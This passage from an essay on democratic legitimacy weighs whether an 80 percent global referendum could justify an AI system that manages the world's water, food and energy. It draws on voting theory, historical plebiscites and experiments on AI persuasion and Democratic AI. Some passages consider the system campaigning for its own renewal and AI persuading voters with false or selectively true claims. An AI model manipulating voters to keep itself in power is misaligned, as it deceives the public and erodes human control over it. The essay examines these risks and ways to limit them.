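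Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about one half. In their model, a rule requiring 51 percent approval is hardly better than one requiring 49, and only unanimity differs in kind from other thresholds. In their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they point out that people who lose a majority vote must accept a decision they could not prevent and cannot claim compensation for the damage. They compare this to the harm from factory smoke drifting over other people's houses. In their view, only the time and effort needed to reach agreement can justify requiring less than everyone's consent.

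The comparison with smoke has a weakness, because people who lose under a unanimity rule may suffer too. If one landowner blocks a flood barrier, the families whose houses flood have also had a decision imposed on them. Rae argued that whenever people disagree, somebody will not get their way, even if the outcome is that nothing changes. Buchanan and Tullock can reply that the landowner did not cause the flood, but that persuades only people who think failing to prevent a harm matters less than causing one.

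Buchanan and Tullock's argument, like Taylor's proof about majority rule, assumes that people don't know which side they will be on. They say their argument has little relevance to a society whose divisions make lasting coalitions predictable. They also assume unanimity at the first stage, when people choose the voting rule itself, but the world's adults have never unanimously agreed that 80 percent of them may decide for the rest.

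### When 80 percent would prefer something else

Majorities of 80 percent can form cycles, just as smaller majorities can among Version A, Version B and having no system. So a plan that wins 80 percent of the vote may not be the best by the voters' own standards. Suppose five equal groups of voters rank five plans for the world's water, labelled A to E (unrelated to Versions A and B).

| Group | Ranking, best to worst |
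|---|---|
| First 20% | A, B, C, D, E |
| Second 20% | B, C, D, E, A |
| Third 20% | C, D, E, A, B |
| Fourth 20% | D, E, A, B, C |
| Fifth 20% | E, A, B, C, D |

Everyone except the second group prefers plan A to plan B, so A beats B by 80 to 20. B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, and E beats A by the same margin. Whichever plan the world adopts, four voters in five would prefer the same alternative. If people now have B and the ballot offers only A as a replacement, A wins 80 percent of the vote, although 80 percent would have chosen E over A.

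Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem in general. MacIver (2017) points out that the same rotating pattern works with any number of plans. With ten plans and ten groups, each plan loses to another by 90 to 10, and with a hundred plans by 99 to 1. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that *T* options are guaranteed to include one that no other can beat if and only if beating an option takes more than (*T*−1)/*T* of the votes. For five plans, that means more than 80 percent.

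If a plan needs the support of more than 80 percent of voters to beat another, five plans cannot form a circle in which each beats the next. Suppose they did, with A beating B, B beating C, C beating D, D beating E, and E beating A. Fewer than 20 percent of voters would disagree with any given result, so the five groups of dissenters would add up to less than 100 percent. At least one voter would then agree with all five results, which no consistent ranking allows.

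Greenberg has a second result, for plans that differ by degrees on several issues. With *m* issues, the required majority must be above *m*/(*m*+1) to guarantee a plan that no other can beat. For example, three equal groups might have favourite plans that form a triangle on two issues. Any plan inside the triangle can lose by two to one, because two of the groups would both gain by moving it towards the side between them. The managing system allocates five resources, so if people disagree about how much of each it should control, the required majority must be above five-sixths, or 83.3 percent.

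These are worst cases. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a 64 percent rule removes all cycles if voters are similar enough. Roughly, this means that people prefer plans closer to their own favourite, and the favourites thin out gradually from one centre instead of forming separate camps. The average voter's favourite plan then sits near enough to the middle of opinion that any rival appeals to at most about 63.2 percent of voters, however many issues there are. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) later proved under more general conditions that no rival can beat the average voter's plan under a 64 percent rule.

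*Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) gives another reason for optimism. An election may involve dozens of issues, but candidates' positions on them tend to be correlated. In the United States Congress, for instance, two dimensions have nearly always accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in members' votes. With fewer independent issues, a less demanding rule is enough to prevent cycles.

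World opinion about resources may not be so orderly, because people in different places want the same water. Suppose five regions of equal population have 20 units of water each. A plan that gives four regions 25 units each and the fifth none could win 80 percent of the vote. The fifth region could then propose 28 units each for three of the other regions, none for the fourth, and 16 for itself. That plan would also win 80 percent. When people are dividing a fixed amount, it is easy to form a large majority and then replace it with another.

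A plan can win 80 percent approval without being the best one, even when people disagree about only one thing. Suppose they disagree about how much of the world's farmland the system should control, and their favourite shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If the system now controls none, a proposal for 40 percent wins 80 percent of the vote, because everyone whose favourite is above 20 percent is closer to 40 than to 0. But a proposal for 50 percent would beat the one for 40, with 55 percent of the vote. In this example, the proposal for 40 percent gets such a large majority against the starting point because few people want a share close to zero.

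### The case against high thresholds

In the same example, an 80 percent rule can keep a plan in force even when most voters want to change it. If the system controls 25 percent of farmland, three-quarters of voters want it to control more, and if it controls 75 percent, three-quarters want it to control less. Neither group is large enough to change the share. Any share between 20 and 80 percent stays in place once set, whereas under majority rule only 50 percent would be stable.

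Supermajority rules favour the existing arrangement, which violates one of the conditions of May's theorem. Under an 80 percent rule, one vote to keep something offsets four votes to end it. The political theorist Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* that supermajority rules also fail to treat citizens with equal respect, because they give more weight to some people's judgments. In 2005, 57.7 percent of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system proposed by a citizens' assembly, and it won majorities in 77 of 79 districts. It failed because the government had required 60 percent.

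Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* replies that such rules still treat each voter identically. This is correct and answers the charge that the rule singles people out by name. But in Version B everyone knows roughly who gains from the existing allocation, so a rule that favours that allocation also favours those people.

People usually defend high thresholds as a way to keep institutions stable, encourage consensus and protect vulnerable minorities. Schwartzberg doubts that they achieve these aims well. They began as a remedy for the problems of unanimity in settings such as papal elections, where cardinals were supposed to all agree but could not. She finds them a crude remedy for the problems of majority rule, because a threshold blocks good changes as readily as bad ones and protects any minority large enough to use it. In the United States Senate, opponents of civil rights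 laws used the filibuster, which takes a supermajority to overcome, against the minority that most needed protection.

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule, because a minority may need to undo a decision as well as prevent one. Suppose an allocation is ruining herders who make up 10 percent of voters. To overturn it, they need the support of just over another 40 percent of voters under majority rule, but another 70 percent under an 80 percent rule. A majority that knows it could lose some of its members also has a reason to treat outsiders decently. This protection is weaker where religion or nationality holds the majority together, because the minority then has little to offer anyone who might change sides.

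A high threshold also changes whose support matters most. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) models a committee that keeps voting between two options until one has enough votes, with members losing something each round. Under majority rule the member in the middle decides the outcome, but under a supermajority rule a more extreme member does. This can help a reluctant minority with a serious grievance, but it equally rewards people who simply lose less by waiting.

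These arguments affect adoption and repeal differently. A high threshold for adoption keeps resources where they are and protects people whom the change would hurt. Once the system is running, the same threshold for repeal makes it harder for people it is hurting to remove it. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, accept high barriers to changing basic rights and the democratic process, but think majorities should be able to pass ordinary laws. A decision to cut a region's water looks like ordinary lawmaking, so on their view a majority should be able to reverse it. Setting up a power that later majorities cannot remove changes the democratic process, so their reasoning supports a high threshold for adopting Version B but gives little support to one for repealing it.

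### How much support the system can lose

Version B's repeal rule may look fair because it requires the same 80 percent share that voted yes. The United States Constitution is a respectable precedent. As Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* describes, nine of the thirteen states had to agree before it took effect, and amendments need a similar supermajority. But the Constitution took effect only among the states that had ratified it. North Carolina and Rhode Island stayed out until they agreed to join, while dissenters under Version B cannot stay out.

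Requiring 80 percent both to adopt the managing system and to remove it also favors whichever arrangement is already in place. If opinion is evenly divided, neither proposal passes, so a world without the system stays without it and a world that already has it keeps it.

Support can fall from 80 percent to just over 20 percent without ending Version B. If support fell by two percentage points a year, a majority would oppose the system after fifteen years. Under Version A, support would be 60 percent at the first scheduled vote and 40 percent at the second, so the system would end after twenty years. Under Version B, it could not end until year thirty. For the last fifteen of those years, most adults would live under a system they wanted to abolish, and by the end many of them would never have voted on it.

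The people who want to keep the system could be concentrated in a few countries. India and China have roughly 2.2 billion adults between them, and six in ten of them could keep Version B even if everyone else on Earth wanted it gone. Some international bodies already let a minority block changes in this way. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that the International Monetary Fund requires 85 percent of votes to amend its rules or change members' quotas. Votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block such changes alone. The World Trade Organization requires three-quarters for some decisions, and the World Health Organization requires two-thirds for amendments.

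A defender can fairly say that a system managing reservoirs and power grids needs some protection from sudden swings in opinion. Farmers and engineers have to plan years ahead, and a repeal after one dry summer could do great damage. But the rules could provide that protection by slowing repeal, without giving a fifth of voters a veto. They could require two majority votes some years apart, for example, or allow a long period for winding the system down.

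### Turnout

In a real ballot, many adults would not vote. If 60 percent of adults voted and 80 percent of them said yes, the yes voters would make up 48 percent of all adults. That is about 2.8 billion people, with 0.7 billion against and 2.4 billion not voting. Turnout must exceed 62.5 percent for an 80 percent yes vote to represent a majority of all adults.

Some referendums require yes votes from a minimum share of the electorate, so that a small but enthusiastic group cannot decide for everyone. In 1979, 51.6 percent of those who voted in Scotland supported a Scottish assembly, but they were only 32.9 percent of the electorate. The law required 40 percent, so the proposal failed. The drawback of such a rule is that it counts people who were ill, busy or indifferent as if they had voted no.

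Turnout matters even more for Version B's repeal rule. If ending the system requires 80 percent of votes cast and 60 percent of adults vote, just over 12 percent of adults can keep it in place. If repeal requires 80 percent of all adults, it fails at that turnout even when every voter supports it.

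## When a yes vote counts as approval

The 80 percent in the test case comes from a ballot in which nobody threatened or bribed the voters and everyone had accurate information. Dictators have announced higher percentages without meeting either condition, so a percentage alone does not show that people approved.

A yes vote expresses approval only if voting no could have made a difference. If engineers had already connected the managing system to every dam and power station, and meant to leave it running whatever the result, a no vote would only register a complaint. Voters also need to know what they stand to gain and lose, and to be safe from punishment, including punishment that nobody has openly threatened. A tenant whose landlord would profit from the system may vote yes to protect her lease, even if the landlord has said nothing. The question has to make clear what each answer will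 do, and officials have to count the votes honestly.

No election meets these conditions perfectly, but small failures matter less when the majority is large. If false advertising persuaded 5 percent of the voters in the test case to vote yes, 75 percent would still have voted yes without it. A large majority offers less protection against a threat or a misleading question, because either can affect nearly every voter.

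Dependence on the AI system is a bigger problem for Version A's later votes than for its first one. After ten years, farmers may rely on the system for water. A secret ballot hides how each farmer voted but not how her district voted, and she may fear that a district that votes no will get less water. Officials could reduce that fear by mixing the ballots of many districts before counting them. Restoring the water boards and grain markets that the system replaced would be harder, and without them a vote to end the system might not be a realistic choice.

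### Near-unanimous plebiscites

In May 1802 the French government asked voters whether Napoleon Bonaparte, already First Consul, should hold the post for life. It reported 3,653,600 yes votes and 8,374 no votes, or 99.8 percent in favour. Voters wrote their answers beside their names in a register, so anyone who opposed Napoleon gave the police a record of it. Nearly half of the seven million people entitled to vote stayed away. In 1804 the French voted in public again, on the succession to Napoleon's new title of emperor, and almost all who voted said yes. Officials had already falsified the result of a plebiscite in 1800. The interior minister, Napoleon's brother Lucien, announced 3 million yes votes, but the historian Claude Langlois showed in 1972 that there had been only about 1.5 million.

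Napoleon might well have won a comfortable majority in an honest vote. *Napoleon and the Foundation of the Empire* (2010) argues that he could not have turned the republic into an empire without wide support, including among ordinary people. But nobody can tell from the registers whether most voters supported him, because supporters and frightened opponents both wrote "yes".

Austria's chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, had planned a plebiscite on the country's future for 13 March 1938. German troops marched in the day before, and the Nazis held their own vote on 10 April. According to the Leo Baeck Institute, a research library on German-speaking Jewry, the voter's card expressly excluded Jews. *The Plebiscite*, published by DÖW, a Vienna archive on Austrian resistance to the Nazis, says between 300,000 and 400,000 people were excluded, mainly Jews and determined opponents of the regime. The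 ballot had a large circle for yes and a smaller one for no, according to the full text in GHDI, a collection of documents on German history. The official result was 99.73 percent yes.

A no vote would have changed nothing. DÖW's *Die propagandistische Vorbereitung der Volksabstimmung* (1988), a collection of documents from the campaign, includes a speech that Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, gave to a crowd in Vienna three days before the vote. He said that the union was already complete and would last for all time. Another speaker had announced a concentration camp for traitors from all over Austria. On voting day, officials in the province of Burgenland insisted that there was no pressure. They reported that three-quarters of the electorate had voted by half past twelve, with four no votes. According to the Nazi party newspaper, many of the workers outside a factory in Hallein were former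 Communists, and some had asked to vote openly so that nobody could suspect them if a few no votes turned up.

The Hallein workers had seen that a secret ballot protects dissenters less when the vote is nearly unanimous. If 60 of the 300 voters in a precinct vote no, each is hard to identify. If only two do, the police can question the handful of people with a known reason to object. Everyone who gives in and votes yes makes it more dangerous for others to vote no.

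Voters who are free to choose can also be nearly unanimous. In 1905 Norwegian men voted by 368,208 to 184 to end their country's union with Sweden, and in 2013 only three of about 1,500 voters in the Falkland Islands opposed remaining a British territory. Voters can agree this closely about national independence or allegiance, but they almost certainly would not about how to divide the world's water. A 99 percent vote for the managing system would therefore be a good reason to investigate how officials had run the ballot.

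A lower approval figure is not necessarily more trustworthy. In 1934, amid intimidation and fraud, 90 percent of German voters approved Hitler's takeover of the president's powers, according to the official results. In 1802 the government of Switzerland, then called the Helvetic Republic, announced that 72 percent had accepted a new constitution, but it had counted everyone who didn't vote as a yes. Among those who voted, 92,423 were against and 72,453 were in favour.

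### Packages that win when every part would lose

Even in a free and honest vote, people may have to accept or reject many things together. Suppose five groups of equal size vote on a managing system that comes as a package of four measures. The table shows each group's gains and losses on a common scale.

| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Measure 4 | Whole package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
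| Group 1 | +3.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Group 2 | −1 | +3.5 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Group 3 | −1 | −1 | +3.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Group 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Group 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

Groups 1 to 4 each come out slightly ahead, so the package passes by 80 to 20. Each measure would have failed by 20 to 80 on its own. If it makes sense to add gains and losses across people, the package also produces a net loss of 2.

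The package passes because each of the first four groups gains more from one measure than it loses from the other three. If people voted yes only when they liked most of the measures, everyone would vote no. But even under that rule, other packages can pass when a majority opposes each measure.

Suppose the ballot would give the AI system control of energy, food, water, land and computing power. One voter in five opposes all of it. Each of the others wants the system to control three of the five resources, and their preferences are spread evenly, so 48 percent of all voters favour AI control of any given resource. Everyone who likes most of the package votes for it, and it passes with 80 percent of the vote. If voters had decided on each resource separately, they would have rejected AI control of every one by 52 to 48 percent.

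This is an example of the Ostrogorski paradox, in which most people support a party or package that goes against the majority's view on most issues. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits the name to Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt, who described the problem in 1976. The example also fits a closely related paradox noticed by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) defines Anscombe's paradox as a case where more than half of the voters disagree with the majority on more than half of the topics. In this example, four-fifths of the voters would lose three of the five separate votes.

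The mathematician Carl Wagner found that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities on the separate issues average at least three-quarters. The paradox requires more than half of the voters to each be on the losing side of more than half of the issues. The losing sides then have more than a quarter of all the votes cast, so the majorities average less than three-quarters. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) concludes that the paradox requires many contested issues. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) adds that a majority of at least three-quarters on every issue also rules out the Ostrogorski paradox.

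An 80 percent vote for the managing system does not show that Wagner's rule is satisfied, because the rule concerns majorities on separate issues, and a single vote on a package does not reveal them. In the example with five resources, those majorities were only 52 percent. The rule also does not account for how much people gain or lose. In the example with four measures, 80 percent of voters oppose each measure, so neither paradox can occur, yet the package still passes.

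A package can also bring benefits that separate votes would prevent. If each of the first four groups gained 5 from its favourite measure instead of 3.5, the package would have a total benefit of 4, even though voters would still reject every measure on its own. Some measures depend on others, so separate votes might produce an AI system that controls farms but not irrigation, a combination hardly anyone wanted.

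The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommends that the parts of a referendum question be intrinsically connected. By that standard, food and water could reasonably be on one ballot. Version B's repeal rule could be on another, since a person may want the system to allocate water and also want a simple majority to be able to end it. The Austrian ballot of 1938 clearly failed the test because it combined approval of the union with Germany and a vote for Hitler's party in a single question.

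### What AI campaigning can do

The companies that built the managing system would probably want it to win and could use AI to argue for it. In Version A, the system could also campaign for its own renewal every ten years.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, a conversation with a persuasive AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of humans achieved.

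| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics themselves. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

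AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims moved opinion further, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Whether participants thought a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

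Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a ballot records what people think on one day, and Version B has no later vote scheduled, so the result would stand even if many yes voters had changed their minds within a year.

Participants in such experiments have agreed to have a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that inserted arguments into everyday conversations. The 3,160 participants, registered voters in three American states, first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation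 at the end.

Velez and his co-authors then treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved the vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect, though a more sensitive measure of opinion did detect a small change. Even after the researchers added features to encourage economic conversations, four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the message. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to deliver it were no more persuaded than the rest. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

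AI would have far more chances to persuade voters in a world ballot than it did with basic income, because many voters would ask a chatbot about the managing system themselves. As an illustration, if the 21-point effect carried over, one such conversation with every voter could raise support from 59 to 80 percent. But opponents could use AI as well, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence so far that the effects seen in studies also occur in real campaigns.

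### When persuasion undermines approval

Campaigns are supposed to change people's minds, so a shift of 21 points does not by itself invalidate a vote. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If an AI correctly tells a farmer that the managing system would have prevented last year's famine, and she votes yes because of it, her approval is better informed than it was. If the AI made the story up, the system she approved of is not the one she would get. Persuasion is harder to tell from manipulation when an AI makes about 37 checkable claims in 15 minutes, as the unrestricted ones did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Listeners could in principle check every claim, but hardly any would.

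A rule against lying would help. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. An AI that was allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. When the researchers told the AI to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theory.

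True statements can mislead voters who hear only some of them. Suppose each of the first four groups gains only 2.5 from its favourite measure in the package of four. Each then loses 0.5 overall, and the fifth group still loses 4, so the package makes everyone worse off. An AI that talks to each voter privately could tell each of the first four groups only about the measure that helps it. The package could then win 80 percent of the vote, even though everything the AI said was true. A politician who promised different things to different groups would run more risk of being caught, because journalists and rivals could compare her speeches.

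AI can also deceive people about what others think. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European referendum in 2029 in which mothers, soldiers and factory workers invented by AI argue for a proposal on thousands of forums. The proposal passes with 58 percent of the vote. Altman recommends labelling AI-generated content, building AI platforms that serve the public interest, and having independent experts audit the algorithms.

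The managing system's campaigns for its own renewal would need stricter limits. In 1995 Ireland's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not spend public money to promote one side of a referendum. A similar rule could bar the system from using the resources it controls to win votes, but let it answer factual questions publicly, giving everyone the same answers.

### Approving what nobody can predict

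Even after an honest campaign, voters would not know how the AI system would behave in thirty years, when it might face unforeseen droughts and inventions. Its makers might also have replaced its software several times by then, leaving little of the system that people had voted for. One could conclude that voters had approved only a description of the system.

Voters always choose without knowing everything their government will do. If approval required knowing this in advance, hardly anyone could approve of any government. People who elected governments in 2019 did not know that those governments would soon close schools because of a pandemic. They had chosen someone to deal with whatever came up.

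This reply is convincing when nobody else knows the answer either. A gambler who bets on a coin toss accepts the risk of losing, but not if the other player has already seen how the coin landed. Suppose the makers had test results showing that the system would cut off small farms in a shortage, and did not publish them. The voters' ignorance would then undermine their approval. If nobody had known what the system would do in a shortage, and the makers had said so, the voters could have approved of taking the risk.

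Ignorance also matters more when a choice is hard to reverse. Suppose the managing system has an 80 percent chance of working as people hope, which would bring a benefit of 1 a year, and a 20 percent chance of not doing so, which would bring a loss of 5 a year. If it cannot be removed for fifty years, the expected result is a loss of 10 (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 250). If people can recognise a bad system and end it after ten years, the expected result is a gain of 30 (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50). A voter could sensibly support Version A and reject Version B while knowing equally little about both. The governments that people elected in 2019 were closer to Version A, since most had to face the voters again within a few years.

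People make irreversible choices, such as having children, without knowing how things will turn out, and nobody concludes that they didn't really choose. A yes voter could likewise understand that Version B was a gamble and approve of it anyway, but she would also be gambling with the food and water of 1.2 billion people who had voted against it.

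## Public acceptance: what experiments and polls show

The 1.2 billion people who voted no might still come to regard the managing system as rightful, as supporters of a losing party usually accept the new government. Nobody has ever held a vote on such a system, but researchers have studied how people react to losing referendums, to rules that an AI designed, and to the idea of AI making political decisions. These studies provide evidence about acceptance, and some writers use "legitimacy" to mean little more than acceptance.

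### Legitimacy as recognition

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" as Weber did, to mean people's belief that a power is rightful. He warns that even a "perfectly benevolent" AI could face a political crisis if people do not see what entitles it to decide. Social media companies gave huge numbers of people new ways to speak and organise, but the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri thinks people see a power as rightful when institutions they already trust write its rules, when they can follow the reasons for its decisions, and when they can take a complaint to someone impartial.

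These conditions would be hard for a worldwide system to meet. Abiri doubts that any single global design can win recognition everywhere, because countries differ in which institutions they trust and what they count as a good reason. A farmer in Denmark might accept a smaller water ration after an independent agency published its calculations, but those calculations might mean little to a farmer who has always taken such disputes to village elders.

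The main objection to equating legitimacy with recognition is that people can recognise an unjust power. For centuries most people thought that husbands had a right to command their wives, and many wives agreed. If recognition were all that mattered, a woman who denied her husband's right would have been wrong until enough people agreed with her. An experiment by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which Abiri himself cites, also suggests that people can recognise an unjust power. Respondents in China considered a policy more legitimate when it had proper legal form, even when it censored online speech and there were no guaranteed rights or independent courts.

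One way to make the recognition view more demanding is to add the philosopher Bernard Williams's proposal that people's acceptance of a power doesn't count if the power itself produced it. This meets Simmons's objection about indoctrination, but somebody has to judge which beliefs count, so legitimacy is no longer just a matter of what people believe. Abiri more modestly proposes that regulators aim for recognition as well as safety, which a government can have good reasons to do even if the recognition view is wrong.

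If legitimacy means recognition, the 80 percent vote is the wrong measure of it, because people can vote no and still accept the result, or vote yes and stop recognising the system the first time it cuts their water.

### How people take losing

Political scientists call the willingness to accept defeat "losers' consent". In a 2005 book of that name, Christopher Anderson and four colleagues argued that democracies depend on it, since winners have little reason to rebel. Surveys regularly find that people who voted for losing parties trust the government less and are less satisfied with democracy. In 1997 Anderson and Christine Guillory compared eleven European democracies and found that this gap was smaller where losing parties shared some power. Version B gives its losers no share in running the system and no date for another vote, so it is close to the worst case for losers' consent.

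Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2019) described imaginary referendums on European Union membership to people in Norway and asked whether the government should follow the result. They varied the turnout, the size of the majority and the winning side, and the answers depended heavily on all three (*How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result of an EU referendum should be implemented*). Almost everyone wanted the government to follow the result under the most favourable combination, but only a quarter did under the least favourable.

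Respondents who disliked the outcome were much less willing to have the government act on it, regardless of turnout or the size of the majority. They also needed a larger majority to accept it. Arnesen suggests that people treat a large majority as a sign of what their community wants and may feel some pressure to conform.

Later experiments showed similar patterns elsewhere. In *Beyond the Ballot*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues report that margin and turnout mattered consistently across seven European countries. In *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*, which describes related experiments with 17,956 people in six countries, Arnesen found that people need more convincing to accept an unwanted change than to accept the status quo.

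These results are fairly encouraging for the managing system. An 80 percent majority with every adult voting is about as clear as a contested referendum could produce, so more dissenters would probably accept it than would accept a 51 percent majority. People's preference for keeping things as they are would work against the system at first, because everyone who voted no would face an unwelcome change, but it would help the system later. If 60 percent voted to end Version B and fell short of the required 80 percent, they might accept that result more readily because it changed nothing.

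However, the respondents were judging hypothetical referendums, and none of them lost any land or water. *Either I win or nobody wins* (Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo), a survey experiment with 3,000 people in Spain on AI and local budgets, quotes earlier research that calls a favourable outcome "the strongest determinant of individuals’ willingness to accept authoritative decisions". For example, about half of Germans accept wind farms in general, but only 35 percent accept them within 500 metres of their homes.

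### An AI that won votes in a game

The closest thing to a trial of a global AI system that manages resources is an experiment by the AI company DeepMind. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an investment game that people played online in groups of four. In each round, every player received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided it among the players. In most games, one player received more coins than the other three.

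The researchers used an AI to find a rule that players would vote for. They first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to play and vote as those people did. The AI then tested rules on these simulated players and learned which rules won votes. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

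Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and the three poorer players each put in the 2 coins they have. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how three standard rules would divide the fund, and what share of votes the AI's rule won against each across all the games.

| Rival rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
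| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The third rule is generous to poorer players, but it gives the richer player in this example little reason to contribute, because she finishes with 7.5 coins when she could have kept all 10. The AI's rule also paid people mainly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it discouraged free riding by returning almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When starting wealth was most unequal, though, the AI's rule won only 47.4 percent against the third rule, effectively a tie.

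The AI's rule did better against human judgment. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of the 244 people who played under both the AI's rule and the trained players, 63.3 percent preferred the AI's rule.

The researchers also trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When wealth was unequal, it paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the fourth. But the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2 percent of voters preferred the first AI's rule. The richer player had some protection in this game because nobody could make her contribute, whereas a system that controlled wells and power stations would not need the cooperation of the people it neglected.

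The experiment shows that an AI can find a way of sharing money that most players prefer to several sensible alternatives. It does not show that they would accept an AI as a ruler, because they saw the two rules only as referees "A" and "B". The players lived in Britain or the United States and could earn at most £8. They had tried both rules before voting, which voters in the world ballot could not do.

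The players' position was also very different from the dissenters'. The chance that a group would play its final rounds under a given rule equalled that rule's share of the group's four votes, so no majority could be sure of imposing its choice. If three players chose the AI's rule, the fourth still had one chance in four of getting her way. Ben Saunders defends this kind of lottery. Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support "AI government", and they leave it to elected representatives to put policies into practice.

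### Managing a shared resource

Koster and others followed this up in 2025 with *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, which uses a game closer to managing a fishery or a river. Four players depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a manager gives them units from the pool, and they choose how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, so the pool lasts if they keep no more than about 29 percent of what they receive. If the pool runs out, nobody gets anything more.

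This time the researchers trained the AI to maximise the players' total earnings over the whole game, without regard to votes. They compared it with simple rules, with 40 groups playing 40-round games under each. When the manager gave everyone equal amounts, free riding usually emptied the pool, and only 5 percent of games finished with all four players still taking part. When it gave units in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60 percent of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round and so had nothing to return.

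Under the AI, 65 percent of games lasted to the end, and in 55 percent of those, all four players were still taking part. The AI was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was high. It usually cut off free riders for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back in.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. The manager gives some weight to equal shares and the rest to what players have returned. The weight on equal shares is (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units the weight on equal shares is about a third, and at 150 it is close to zero.

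A newer version of the AI produced higher total earnings than the simple rule, with 80 groups playing under each. But the players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. This may be partly because the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked but had told players only the AI's goal. The simple rule also left players with more equal earnings. Even so, the result counts against assuming that people will accept whichever system makes them richest, and it fits Abiri's view that people want reasons they can follow.

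### When people know that an AI decides

In other experiments, researchers tell people who is deciding. In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich showed 572 members of a German online panel the same chart of the European Union's annual budget. They told some that politicians alone had decided the budget, some that an AI alone had, and the rest that politicians had approved an AI's suggestions.

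People rated the AI deciding alone lowest on every measure. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated the process 0.35 points less fair and appropriate than when politicians decided, and their acceptance of the decision was lower by the same amount. They also thought the AI was less likely to achieve the budget's goals. Everyone saw the same budget, so its content can't explain these differences. When politicians approved the AI's suggestions, the ratings were about the same as for politicians alone, except that people felt they had less say.

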